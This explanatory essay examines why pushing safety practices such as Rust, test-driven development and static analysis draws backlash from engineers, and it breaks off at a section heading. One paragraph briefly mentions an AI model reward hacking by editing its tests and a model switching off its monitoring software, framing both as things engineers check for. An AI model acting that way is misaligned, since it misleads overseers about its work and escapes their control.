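# Advocacy for engineering safety practices and the backlash it provokes among practitioners

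## Safety practices, their advocates and what counts as backlash

A safety practice is a way of working meant to prevent failures or harm, such as writing tests before code. Engineers who believe in one often urge it on colleagues, which sometimes turns those colleagues against it. On 31 October 2025 Julian Andres Klode, a developer of APT, the program that installs software on the Debian operating system, announced that APT would require the programming language Rust from May 2026 at the earliest. In *Hard Rust requirements from May onward*, Klode (2025) wrote that volunteers who keep Debian running on unusual or ageing processors had six months to get Rust working there or "sunset the port". Another Debian developer, Joerg Jaspert, allowed that there might be really good reasons for the change, but the announcement angered him. Jaspert (2025) read it as telling those volunteers that they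 did not matter.

Klode acted there as an advocate, a person or body that urges others to adopt a safety practice. The volunteers were practitioners, engineers whose daily work the practice would change. Klode could do more than urge because he was also a maintainer, someone who decides which changes enter a part of a shared code base and is responsible for it afterwards.

### The practices

A memory-safe language by default rules out errors such as reading past the end of an array or using memory that the program has already given back. Suppose a program sets aside eight bytes for a name and someone enters twelve. In C, a careless program can copy all twelve, and the last four overwrite whatever lies next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who chooses those four bytes well may be able to take over the program. Ordinary Rust code checks the length and halts if the name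 doesn't fit. For some other errors, such as using freed memory, the Rust compiler refuses to build the program. *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) explains that, as a result, the compiler sometimes rejects a program that would have been safe. Rust therefore has the keyword `unsafe`, which programmers use to mark code whose safety the compiler cannot check.

Test-driven development (TDD) is programming in short cycles that each begin with a failing test. For example, a programmer working on a calendar writes a test that checks that 1900 is not a leap year. The test fails because the code checks only whether the year is divisible by four. She adds the rule for centuries, and the test passes. Then she tidies the code, runs all the tests again and starts the next cycle.

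Static analysis automatically checks program code for likely defects without running it. A typical warning is that line 40 reads a customer's address even though the search on line 38 returns nothing when no customer matches. If an earlier step guarantees a match, the warning is a false positive, meaning the defect doesn't exist, and the programmer has wasted the time she spent checking the warning.

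Secure coding means following rules and reviewing code to keep out flaws that attackers can exploit. One common rule is never to paste what a user types into the text of a database command. Otherwise, a visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` in a password field may turn the password check into a condition that is always true. A programmer who follows the rule sends the typed text separately, as data, so the database never treats it as part of the command.

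An alignment practice is a routine that makes an AI system act as its developers intend, or reveals when it does not. For example, engineers might read a sample of a model's highest-scoring training attempts to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the task. A model might do this by editing the tests that its code had to pass. Before releasing a model, engineers might also record what it does when given a chance to switch off the software that monitors it.

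### Four reasons why a practice goes unused

When a team does not use a practice, often nobody on the team has heard of it, though an advocate may attribute this to resistance. Programmers typically know only a small subset of the tools that could help them, according to Murphy-Hill, in *An Adoption Theory of Secure Software Development Tools*. UF/IFAS's *Planned Behavior Change* reports that researchers who study how new methods spread now count "no knowledge" as a separate stage. An advocate can easily check for ignorance by asking the engineer to describe the practice, explaining it if she cannot, and seeing whether she takes it up.

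Other engineers know the practice well and decline it for good reasons. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard work on how new ideas spread, the sociologist Everett Rogers (2003) warns against assuming that everyone should adopt a good one. His example is the mechanical tomato picker, which suited California's large farms but was too expensive for small growers, thousands of whom had to give up tomatoes. A Debian volunteer whose processor has no working Rust compiler is in a similar position. An engineer whose refusal is reasoned can say what would have to change for her to adopt the practice, adopts it when that change comes, and doesn't object in the meantime to people using it elsewhere.

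Compliance on paper can look like successful adoption. Payments and other incentives raise the number of adopters, but Rogers (1983) concluded that the quality of such adoptions may be low, because people who adopted partly for the reward have less reason to continue. In software, the signs of paper compliance are tests that check nothing, or warnings that someone dismisses by the hundred a minute after they appear. To detect it, an observer has to compare the records with the work and see whether the practice continues once nobody is checking.

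Backlash is active opposition to a practice or its advocates that the advocacy itself helped to produce. An engineer who quietly ignores a memo is not part of a backlash, because his opposition isn't active. Neither is one who campaigns against a tool because it deleted his files, since the advocacy didn't produce his opposition. Showing that advocacy contributed to opposition is hard, because it requires comparing similar engineers who were urged in different ways to adopt the same practice, with the same burden. The fact that opposition followed advocacy is weak evidence on its own. Rogers also describes "innovation negativism", in which one failed innovation leads people to reject later ones, so an advocate can face hostility caused by a predecessor's failure.

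Jaspert rewrote Klode's message, replacing the instruction to sunset the port with a request that volunteers work out how they would "keep a version of apt working". He thought the new version carried basically the same information in a better tone. This is close to the right comparison, but the rewrite also changes the choices available. Klode's wording gave volunteers two options, getting a Rust compiler working or ending their port, while Jaspert's leaves room for a third, such as keeping an older APT alive. A calmer response to the rewrite could therefore have come from the politeness or from the extra option.

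### Why preventive practices spread slowly

Low uptake can also look like backlash when it has another cause. Rogers opens his book with a two-year campaign to persuade the two hundred families of Los Molinas, a village in Peru, to boil their drinking water. It persuaded eleven. Rogers gives more weight to a local belief that only sick people should drink boiled water than to the manner of the health worker, Nelida, though poor families regarded her as a "snooper" who had come to pry for dirt. The record of her visits also supports his view. Nelida visited twenty-one families fifteen to twenty-five times each, and all eleven converts came from that group. She may have picked the families most likely to agree, but there is no sign that persistence by itself drove people away.

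Rogers explains the speed at which an innovation spreads mainly by five attributes, all of them as potential adopters perceive them:

- Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces.
- Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, past experience and needs.
- Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use.
- Trialability is how far people can try it on a small scale first.
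- Observability is how easily others can see its results.

Complexity slows adoption and the other four speed it up. Rogers considers relative advantage and compatibility particularly important.

Preventive innovations do badly on this list. Rogers defines them as innovations that a person adopts to avoid a possible unwanted event, and his examples include seat belts, insurance and vaccination. Their relative advantage is hard to demonstrate because the reward comes later than the effort, at an unknown time. They are also hard to observe, because successful prevention results in what Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, call a "non-event". A team that moves to Rust and has no buffer overflow for two years cannot point to one it avoided. A team that stayed with C could, with luck, have the same record while spending less.

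Good evidence does not always lead people to adopt a safety practice quickly, and the delay need not come from resentment. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795. Rogers attributes the delay partly to rival remedies, each with its own champions, and partly to the modest standing of James Lind, the naval physician who confirmed the effect in 1747.

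Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen expected a preventive quality to make people less willing to adopt an innovation, but they found the opposite. In their survey of 284 people in Finland about renting a solar panel in a shared solar park or buying solar electricity, the preventive quality raised the intention to adopt more than any other factor they measured. This counts against the idea that prevention in itself puts people off. It is weaker evidence about the speed of adoption, because the respondents were visitors to an electricity company's website who only had to state an intention, whereas Rogers's argument concerns what people do when they face the expense or effort of adopting.

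Rust can serve as a worked example of the five attributes. Much of the material comes from *Identifying Barriers to Adoption for Rust through Online Discourse* (Zeng and Crichton, 2019), which analysed 50 popular articles about the language and their comments. Eighteen of the articles were experience reports or comparisons with other languages. The scores below are judgements for a team that already maintains a large C program. A team starting from scratch would score Rust higher on compatibility and trialability.

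| Attribute | Score for Rust | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative advantage | High, though mostly preventive | Seven of the 18 articles credited Rust with eliminating run-time errors, and five with eliminating data races (bugs in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other's data). |
| Compatibility | Low | Rust forbids some ways of handling memory that are routine in C. Facebook's Mononoke project at first could not use outside Rust packages, because the company had its own build system. |
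| Complexity | High, which counts against it | Complaints about the borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces the memory rules, were the second most common. In a 2017 survey, a quarter of those who had tried Rust and dropped it found it too intimidating, hard or complicated. |
| Trialability | Middling | A small separate tool makes an easy trial. Only one of the 50 articles directly described putting Rust into an existing system. |
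| Observability | Low for safety, high for convenience | Six of the 18 articles praised Cargo, Rust's tool for building programs and fetching packages, which shows its worth on the first day. |

The complexity score is now the most outdated. In 2026 the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used AI agents to move 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun's lead developer estimated that the job would have taken three people a year by hand. Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's designers, writes in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026) that the language is a really good fit for such agents. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Bun port also suggests it. Maintainers still have to understand the translated code, and about 4% of it sits inside `unsafe` blocks. The Russian news item *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026) reports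 that Zig's founder responded with a harsh post the day after Bun's lead developer published his account of the port.

### Five explanations of resentment

Rogers's account covers slowness, and slowness needs no ill feeling at all. Where ill feeling does appear, five explanations compete.

Advocates may promise larger reductions in bugs or development time than anyone has measured. Engineers who try the practice and do not see these gains become more skeptical of the next promise. If this explains the backlash, resentment should be strongest where advocates promised the most, and an advocate who claims less for the same practice should provoke less of it.

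The backlash may instead come from the daily burden of using a tool, in which case the advocate's manner hardly matters. Engineers would resent a tool that is slow and gives too many unhelpful warnings even if nobody had urged them to use it. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), a review of research on static analysis for security, found many such usability problems. Toolmakers can fix some of them, but others are inherent in the technique and take developers' time however good the tool is.

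Shifting work onto the wrong people is a separate explanation for backlash, because the grievance may be large even when the total work is small. In the Debian case, the APT developers would get safer code for reading packages, while the volunteers would have to make a compiler work on an old processor. Tagliamonte (2025), replying in the same thread, welcomed the news and said the effect on ports had a simple solution, which was for anyone upset to help maintain Rust for their processor. That work would have fallen to the same volunteers. A dispute over Rust in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was also partly about who does the extra work.

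When people blame zealots for the backlash, they usually mean that advocates make moral accusations. An advocate who treats refusal as carelessness gives colleagues a reason to defend their character instead of weighing the practice. The accusation may also provoke reactance, the urge to resist a message because it seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. Both sides make accusations. Sarnacki describes critics who say that Rust programmers would promote Fil-C, a newer way of making existing C and C++ programs memory-safe, if they really cared about safety. Sarnacki in turn suspects that much of the recent criticism of Rust is disingenuous.

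The last candidate is loss of control over one's own work. Engineers may object to a practice they would have chosen freely, because someone else chose it for them. *DASP* (2022), a framework for getting developers to adopt security practices, lists the limits tools place on developers' autonomy as a factor to consider. Jaspert raised a version of this objection when he wrote that one maintainer should not decide alone to drop old ports. If control is what matters, giving engineers a real say should calm them even if the burden and the wording stay the same.

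These explanations can act together, and a quarrel from January 2020 shows how hard they are to separate. Nikolay Kim had written actix-web, a popular Rust framework for building web services, and other Rust programmers found that it used `unsafe` far more than it needed to. They sent complaints and corrections, and Kim rejected many of the corrections. Klabnik writes in *A sad day for Rust* that by the third round, some people on Reddit had gone far beyond what was acceptable, and Kim quit. Kim's own statement, quoted by DevClass in *Rust framework dev says ‘I’m done with Open Source’…has second thoughts*, mentions rudeness and personal comments, but also that few people offered help and many assumed the project had a large team. A few days later he handed the project to a new leader. The quarrel involved accusation, unpaid work and a struggle over who decides what goes into the code. The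 explanation that advocates make claims beyond the evidence fits poorly, since the critics had found a real fault and Kim said he was glad of it.

Quarrels like this one are also a biased sample of all adoptions, so counting them cannot show how often advocacy backfires. When Klode made his announcement, Rust was already a hard requirement on every Debian release architecture and on all but four of the other ports, as he pointed out in the thread, so most of the adoption had happened before the argument started. Samples drawn from discussion forums are filtered further. Zeng and Crichton considered only posts with at least 200 or 250 upvotes, depending on the forum, and they caution that a lack of discussion does not necessarily imply a lack of adoption.

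It probably also distorts the choice among the five explanations. An engineer who finds a tool too slow can switch it off without telling anyone, but one who feels insulted is likely to respond in public. The visible record should therefore overstate how much backlash comes from feeling accused and understate how much comes from the daily burden of following the practices. Correcting for this requires evidence from people who never joined an argument, such as surveys of ordinary developers or logs of which warnings they fix.

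## Checking what test-driven development achieves before urging it on others

Test-driven development is a good case for checking whether advocates promised too much, because researchers have measured its effects on students and professionals who took no part in the arguments about it. Kent Beck, who did most to popularise it, set out the promises in *Test-Driven Development: By Example* (2003). Ghafari, Gross and colleagues (2020), in *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?*, summarise them as higher productivity, fewer faults for users, a cleaner internal structure and better tests.

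The reasoning behind these promises is plausible. A programmer who has to write a test first must break the problem into small pieces. She can also keep running the tests, which fail when a later change breaks something that used to work. Two later advocates, Jeffries and Melnik, called TDD "the art of fearless programming". *An Empirical Assessment on Affective Reactions of Novice Developers* (Romano, Fucci and colleagues, 2019) connects this phrase with the safety net that the tests provide.

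A programmer could get much the same safety net as test-driven development (TDD) provides by writing a small piece of code and then immediately writing a test for it. Researchers call this incremental or iterative test-last development. If TDD does no better than test-last work in equally small steps, an advocate has little reason to insist on writing the test first.

### Small steps and the order of writing

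Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, examined which elements of TDD matter. They ran five-day workshops at a Finnish security company and an Estonian company that makes online entertainment platforms. The 39 professional developers worked alone on up to three programming tasks, which were to steer a vehicle around a grid, keep score in bowling, and add features to a program that recommends concerts. The researchers told them to use TDD on some tasks and, on others, to work in small steps and write tests after the code. Discarding incomplete records left 82 observations, each of one developer's work on one task.

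A plug-in in the editor logged what the developers did and divided the work into cycles, each ending when all the tests passed. The researchers then calculated four measures:

- Granularity is the median length of a cycle in minutes.
- Uniformity is the median distance between the length of a cycle and that median, so a low value means a steady rhythm.
- Sequencing is the percentage of cycles in which the developer wrote the test before the code.
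- Refactoring effort is the percentage of cycles that went into tidying existing code.

For example, a developer whose cycles last 4, 5, 5, 6 and 20 minutes has a granularity of 5. The distances from 5 are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 15, so her uniformity is 1, and the 20-minute cycle has little effect on either measure.

To score the finished programs, the researchers split each task into small features and wrote a set of automatic checks for each. They treated a feature as attempted if at least one of its checks passed. Their two formulas were:

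quality = 100 × the average, over attempted features, of (checks passed ÷ all checks for that feature)

productivity = 100 × (checks passed ÷ all checks for the whole task) ÷ minutes worked

Suppose a developer attempts three features and passes 5 of 15 checks on the first, 2 of 10 on the second and 8 of 10 on the third. Quality is the average of those fractions (0.33, 0.20 and 0.80), or 44%. A developer who passes 45 of a task's 50 checks in three hours has passed 90% in 180 minutes, a productivity of 0.5% per minute.

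The statistical model that best balanced accuracy and simplicity predicted quality as 77.7 − 0.34 × granularity − 0.43 × uniformity − 0.25 × refactoring effort. It predicts that a developer with the average cycle length of eight minutes would score about 14 points higher than one with cycles of almost 50 minutes, the longest in the data. Leaving out sequencing improved both this model and the one for productivity. Fucci and colleagues concluded that the benefits of TDD may come from small, steady steps, and that developers could write tests and code in whichever order they prefer.

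If this is right, advocates and their opponents have been arguing about the wrong part of TDD. Writing the test first gives the practice its name, and it is also the part that programmers find counterintuitive. An advocate who insists on it tries her colleagues' patience over the part with the weakest evidence. She could instead ask for short cycles with tests in each one and let her colleagues decide whether to write the test or the code first, which would also leave them more control over their work.

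However, the finding about order is less certain than one from a controlled experiment. The correlation between sequencing and quality was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.33 for 82 observations. The correlation between cycle length and quality was about −0.27, so the data don't rule out that writing tests first helps as much as shortening the cycles. The developers wrote the test first in only a third of their cycles on average, so the study provides little evidence about developers who nearly always do.

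The case for short cycles also has weaknesses. Nobody assigned the cycle lengths, so good programmers may both work in short cycles and write better code. Müller and Höfer, whose work Fucci and colleagues discuss, found that cycle length and its variation most distinguished TDD experts from novices. The separate effect of uniformity was not statistically significant, and the whole model explained only 12% of the variation in quality. The apparent harm from refactoring may be a measurement error, since the plug-in couldn't distinguish pure refactoring from refactoring during which a developer added new, untested code.

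Two controlled experiments by Pančur and Ciglarič, which Fucci and colleagues also describe, provide better evidence on order. The experiments compared TDD with test-last work in steps of similar size and found no effect of order on quality or productivity. Pančur and Ciglarič suspected that TDD had looked superior in other studies because the comparison groups worked in much larger steps. Fucci and colleagues still say TDD may have advantages that their own tasks could not reveal, because every requirement was fixed and known from the start. In ordinary work, writing a test first may expose a requirement that nobody has thought through.

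### Case studies at Microsoft and IBM

The strongest evidence for TDD comes from real products. In a 2008 paper, Nagappan and colleagues compared three Microsoft teams and one IBM team that used TDD with similar teams that did not. Aranda (2012), in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, considers it one of the stronger papers on the subject. The study measured defect density, the number of defects found before release per thousand lines of code. According to the results reproduced in the blog post *Study on benefits of TDD*, the IBM team, which wrote device drivers, had 61% of the defect density of its comparison team. The figures for the Microsoft teams were 38% for Windows, 24% for MSN and 9% for Visual Studio.

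Managers estimated that TDD had lengthened initial development by 15–35%. The teams thought lower maintenance costs made up for this, according to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009). Both statements are impressions, whereas the defect counts come from records.

Aranda points out that the Microsoft teams had chosen TDD as a group and that nobody enforced or monitored it. He calls it an open question whether the practice would have worked as well if it had been imposed. Teams that volunteer for a demanding practice may already be more careful than others, in which case some of the difference would have existed without TDD.

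The results also depend on what the other teams were doing. A member of the MSN project presented the results at an internal conference, and Microsoft's write-up, *Test driven development is good*, contrasts TDD with "just hacking out code". In an earlier IBM case study, Maximilien and Williams found about half as many defects with TDD as in a similar system, whose developers had tested it ad hoc. Such comparisons support regular testing, which few engineers dispute, but they can't show that the tests have to be written first.

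Even in the longest success story, the tests did not always come first. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice*, Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien followed an IBM team through five years and more than ten releases and reported a sustained improvement in quality. The team wrote its tests "before or while" it wrote the code.

### Pooled studies and experiments

Rafique and Misic combined 27 studies in *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity* and found a small improvement in quality and little or no effect on productivity. In the industrial studies, both the quality gain and the productivity loss were much larger, which fits the pattern at Microsoft and IBM.

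*Improving Development Practices through Experimentation* (Santos, Spisak and colleagues, 2018) reports different results for TDD depending on how the studies were combined. A less formal analysis of all 17 studies of quality slightly favoured TDD. In a stricter analysis of only 11 of them, TDD did better than the waterfall approach, in which programmers write the whole system before testing it, but worse than test-last development in small steps.

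Experiments inside companies have not reproduced the large gains either. For *Does the performance of TDD hold across software companies and premises?*, Santos, Järvinen and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments at the security company F-Secure and one at Bittium, a telecommunications company. The 33 developers were new to TDD. Writing tests after the code, in small steps, did better than TDD in three of the four experiments. Across all four, it was seven percentage points ahead, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from about 14 points in its favour to half a point in favour of TDD).

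At Bittium, the developers' programs passed an average of 15% of the checks when they worked test-last and 2.5% when they used TDD. The sessions lasted two and a quarter hours, and the score included checks for features that a developer never reached, so it partly measured speed, and people are slow when they have just learned a method.

Santos, Spisak and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Paf, a Nordic gaming company whose managers were considering TDD. They trained 15 developers and found that TDD did slightly better than both the developers' usual methods and test-last work in small steps. They advised against immediate adoption because the difference was so small, and suggested that Paf move some developers to TDD and repeat the experiment once those developers had more experience.

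All 13 industrial case studies of software quality that Santos, Järvinen and colleagues collected favoured TDD. Munir and colleagues had earlier found the same in the seven studies they rated highly for both rigour and relevance to industry, though none of the seven was a controlled experiment. The case studies probably overstate TDD's benefits, since the teams often volunteered and TDD was often compared with poor alternatives. Controlled experiments last only hours and most participants are beginners, so these experiments probably understate the benefits.

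*A Longitudinal Cohort Study on the Retainment of Test-Driven Development* (Fucci, Romano and colleagues, 2018) followed 30 computer science students at the University of Bari through four sessions over about five months. The students worked in their own way in two sessions and used TDD in the other two, after learning it between the first and second sessions. *Studying Test-driven Development and its Retainment Over a Six-month Time Span* (Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues, 2021) later added a fault-detection score, which reflects how well the students' tests catch small errors that researchers plant in the code. The table gives the averages.

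| Session | Method | Tasks | Quality | Checks in students' own tests | Fault-detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 November 2016 | Own way | Bowling, rover | 59.4 | 4.9 | 32.0 |
| 7 December 2016 | TDD | Game of Life, spreadsheet | 63.1 | 7.8 | 32.1 |
| 3 May 2017 | Own way | Game of Life, spreadsheet | 63.1 | 7.9 | 32.0 |
| 4 May 2017 | TDD | Bowling, rover | 58.5 | 10.1 | 48.5 |

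TDD made no significant difference to quality or productivity. But the students wrote significantly more tests with it, an average of 9.0 checks against 6.4 without it, and those tests were better at finding faults. Fucci, Romano and colleagues recommend TDD to companies for this reason.

The order of the sessions weakens that recommendation. On the bowling and rover tasks, the students wrote twice as many checks with TDD, but they used their own way in the first session and TDD in the last, after months of further study. On the other two tasks, TDD came first, and the advantage disappeared. General practice in testing may therefore account for part of the gain. Fucci, Romano and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the students had learned from TDD to write more tests and kept doing so when they went back to their own way. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations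 because it had no group that never learned TDD.

### When "they weren't doing it properly" is a fair defence

Ghafari and colleagues examined a decade of research and identified five reasons that could explain why the results conflict. Researchers define TDD differently, recruit people who have just learned it, set artificial exercises, have participants start new programs instead of changing existing ones, and compare TDD with different alternatives. The review doesn't estimate how much each reason contributes. It also notes that little is known about long-term costs. In one financial product studied after eight years of development, the tests, which also have to be maintained, had grown much faster than the code they tested.

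Advocates can answer any disappointing result by saying that the programmers were not really doing TDD, and sometimes they are right. In the two TDD sessions at Bari, the students wrote the test first in only about 25% of their cycles, so the study is a poor test of strict TDD. A trial with beginners can also easily miss a benefit that appears later. Baldassarre and colleagues describe a month-long study by Latorre of 30 professionals who had not used TDD before. After a short practice session, they followed the prescribed cycle 80–90% of the time, but only the most experienced regained their earlier productivity.

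The defence that a team didn't do TDD properly stops being fair when "properly" means "successfully", because then no result could count against TDD. Nobody monitored whether the Microsoft teams followed the cycle, and the IBM team in the five-year study wrote some tests alongside the code. An advocate who counts these studies as evidence for TDD can't consistently dismiss failures on the grounds that the programmers followed the cycle just as loosely.

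She can avoid this by defining the practice in advance. She might claim that after three months of use, developers who write the test first in at least 80% of cycles will leave fewer defects than colleagues who work test-last in steps of the same length. The plug-in that Fucci and colleagues used could check whether the developers met the condition. If they did and left no fewer defects than their colleagues, that would refute the claim. If the benefit takes three months to appear, she should also tell developers that they need that time before they see it.

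A manager deciding whether to introduce TDD instead needs to know what will happen when she tells an ordinary team to use it. Some of the team will drift away from the cycle, as the students did, so she has no reason to discount the students' results, however far they strayed from it.

### How many developers practise it, and whether they like it

Strict TDD is rare even among people who say they use it. Beller and colleagues recorded what 2,443 developers did in their editors over two and a half years. Ghafari and colleagues report that only 2.2% of the sessions in which developers ran tests contained strict TDD, and that those who claimed to practise it neither followed it strictly nor used it for all their changes. Baldassarre and colleagues, whose account of the same research covers 594 open-source projects, add that only 16 developers used TDD for more than a fifth of their changes.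 TDD appeared in just 12% of the projects that claimed to use it.

Borle and colleagues searched public projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and found TDD in 0.8% of the 256,572 that contained test files. This method could miss some users, because a project's history records when a developer submitted files but not the order in which she typed them. The editor recordings avoid that problem and also give a low figure. Borle and colleagues found no significant difference between the TDD projects and similar ones in the number of bug fixes or the speed of work.

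An advocate who demands strict TDD may therefore be holding colleagues to a standard she does not meet herself. She could check by recording her activity in her editor for a week. The low figures alone are not evidence of backlash.

Romano and colleagues came closer to measuring resentment by asking novices how TDD felt. They randomly assigned 15 of 29 final-year students at the University of Basilicata to learn TDD and use it for a three-hour task, while the other 14 worked however they liked. Afterwards the students rated their pleasure, excitement, feeling of control and liking on illustrated nine-point scales, once for the whole approach, once for writing the code and once for testing it.

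The TDD group liked its approach less than the group that worked freely. The effect size was 0.60, meaning that if one student is picked at random from each group, the one who worked freely is 60 percentage points more likely to have given the higher rating than the lower one. The TDD group also liked writing the code less and was less happy while testing. Both groups completed similar amounts of work, so the students who disliked TDD were not simply reacting to a worse result.

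With twelve comparisons, one or two may look significant by chance. Applying the usual strict correction leaves only the TDD group's lower liking for the whole approach significant. Even that could be due to either TDD itself or the lack of choice, because the comparison group could choose its method and the TDD group could not. Romano and colleagues suggest that this freedom may explain why the comparison group was happier while testing. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they felt in control, so those ratings don't support the explanation, but a sample of 29 students could easily miss a moderate difference.

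Two replications did not confirm the dislike. Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues (2022), in *Affective reactions and test-driven development*, repeated the experiment with 59 undergraduates at Bari and 13 graduate students at Salerno, and found no significant difference in either group or in all three experiments combined. The best candidate they found for explaining the conflicting results was experience, since students who had spent more months writing tests after their code disliked TDD more. A survey of people with TDD experience at a software conference also suggested this link.

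The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. It is plausible, though, and would matter to an advocate, because the colleagues who already test their code carefully would be the most likely to dislike TDD, and they also have the least to gain from it. Nobody in these experiments accused the participants of carelessness, so any dislike they felt came from the method or from having to use it.

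### What an advocate could truthfully have claimed

Advocates of test-driven development (TDD) had little evidence for promising higher productivity. They had considerable evidence for promising fewer defects than with haphazard testing, but much less for promising fewer than with frequent testing in small steps. Evidence on design was mixed, with some researchers measuring better internal structure and others worse. A careful advocate could have known most of this by 2014, when David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, attacked TDD in an essay, because the meta-analysis by Rafique and Misic had already appeared. Overclaiming is therefore a credible explanation for some of the hostility to TDD, although none of these studies measured whether engineers who had heard bigger promises resented it more.

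An honest advocate could have said something like: "Work in steps of five to ten minutes, each ending with a passing test. Several teams at Microsoft and IBM that chose TDD had far fewer defects than similar teams, though their managers estimated that the first version took 15–35% longer. Nobody has shown that the test must come first. Some people find that writing it first helps them think, so try that on new code for a few weeks and keep doing it if it helps." The time estimate comes from teams who wrote their tests by hand, so an advocate would need new measurements before repeating it to engineers whose AI agents write the tests.

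This version is less inspiring than a promise of fearless programming. It requires almost no change from a team that already tests in small steps, and it gives a programmer who dislikes writing tests first no reason to defend herself.

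## Keeping the daily cost low with static analysis tools

An advocate who claims no more than the evidence supports can still lose her colleagues' support if the practice wastes their time every day. Static analysis tools have often had this problem. Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers who had used such tools for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). All 20 considered the tools beneficial, but nearly all also described things that discouraged them from using the tools.

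### What developers complain about

Sixteen of the participants worked at a large company, and the other four were graduate students with industry experience. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, they talked about tools they had used, and most ran one while thinking aloud. They then described or sketched a better tool. The table shows how many participants had each kind of complaint.

| Subject | Developers who complained, out of 20 | Typical complaint |
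| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding a warning | 19 | It does not explain why the code is a problem or how to fix it. |
| Adjusting the tool | 17 | There is no easy way to set one warning aside for later. |
| Fit with daily work | 15 | The tool is slow, or the developer has to leave her editor to use it. |
| The list of warnings | 14 | It is long, badly organised and full of false positives. |
| Teamwork | 9 | Colleagues cannot easily share their settings. |

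False positives were therefore only part of the problem, and some participants said they would mind them less if the tool presented its warnings better. *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* (Umann and Porkoláb, 2025) reports a similar result from a 2016 survey of 375 Microsoft developers. They ranked false positives third among the things that make such tools hard to use, behind unsuitable checks enabled by default and bad warning messages.

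None of the main complaints was about a pushy colleague. This is only weak evidence that the daily burden of using a tool causes more trouble than pushy advocates do, because the interviewers asked mainly about tools. They also spoke only to people who had tried one, so they missed anyone an advocate had already put off.

*Why Do Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools?* (2020), a later study, examined why developers do use these tools. According to Umann and Porkoláb's summary, almost 80% of the developers in it said the tools helped them write better code, and more than 20% said they coded faster. About 30% used a tool because of company policy. On average, the developers looked closely at only 65.1% of the warnings. The two studies' findings are compatible, since developers can value a tool without looking closely at about a third of its warnings.

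### How a tool loses trust

Bessey, Block and colleagues turned a university research project into Coverity, a commercial static analysis tool with about 700 customers by the end of 2009. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), they write that, in their experience, a false-warning rate above 30% easily causes problems. Developers start to ignore the tool altogether, and real defects get lost among the false warnings. Because they trust the tool less, developers dismiss complicated warnings as false, which lowers their trust further.

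Correct warnings can also start this cycle if developers don't understand them. At one sales meeting, a programmer disputed Coverity's correct warning about code that wrote past the end of an array. He insisted that the C standard allowed writing one place beyond the end, and a heated argument didn't change his mind.

The earliest warnings matter most. Bessey and colleagues suggest that perhaps three false warnings at the start are enough for people to dismiss the tool. If half of all warnings are false and they appear in random order, the first three will all be false for one team in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If 20% are false, this happens to fewer than one team in a hundred. Showing the most certain warnings first would reduce the chance further.

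Coverity's developers aimed for less than 20% false positives in their established checks and accepted missing real defects to achieve this. For many years they left out checks for concurrency errors, which they could find but not easily explain to users. They also tried to keep the results from changing by more than 5% between versions. One customer had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when an upgrade that improved the tool raised the count to 3,600. The manager was furious because the increase made his team's record look worse.

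The company also learned that arguing "reliably kills sales". It preferred large meetings, where a respected colleague might confirm a defect that a programmer doubted. These are the recollections of people selling a product, who give no measurements to support the 30% figure, but they had a strong financial reason to notice what drove customers away.

### The cost of finding one real defect

Suppose a tool produces N warnings, checking each takes h hours on average, and a share p of them are true. The developer spends N × h hours and finds N × p real defects, so

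hours per real defect = (N × h) ÷ (N × p) = h ÷ p

Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) mentions that engineers might spend hours on a problem that turns out to be noise. Half an hour is a more cautious assumption for an ordinary warning. If 20% of the warnings are false, finding each real defect takes an average of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 hours, or about 38 minutes. If 90% are false, it takes five hours.

When 30% of warnings are false positives, developers spend 43 minutes per defect fixed, only five more than at 20%. The extra checking time can't explain why Coverity's customers lost patience at around 30%. Loss of trust explains it better. If developers wrongly dismiss half the true warnings, they spend twice as long, 86 minutes, per defect fixed.

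Five hours may still be worth spending to find a flaw that would let an attacker steal customer records. This may be why users of security tools tolerate more noise. In a 2024 survey that Umann and Porkoláb describe, respondents who changed their security tool's settings switched checks on more often than off.

When a defect is rare, even an accurate tool produces mostly false warnings. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions contain a certain defect. A tool catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 sound functions, or about 100. About 92% of its 109 warnings are false. If each warning takes half an hour to check, finding each real defect takes about six hours. If 500 functions had the defect, the same tool would find 450 of them and wrongly flag 95 sound functions. Only 17% of the warnings would then be false, and finding each real defect would take about 36 minutes.

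Advocates and their colleagues can easily misunderstand each other because both the 1% and the 92% are sometimes called the "false-positive rate". An advocate who promises a rate of 1% will seem dishonest to a colleague who has just dismissed eleven false warnings in a row. When the tool checks careful programmers' code, a larger share of its warnings are false because there are fewer defects to find. The same arithmetic applies to other searches for rare events, such as checks for reward hacking.

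### What Google and Facebook changed

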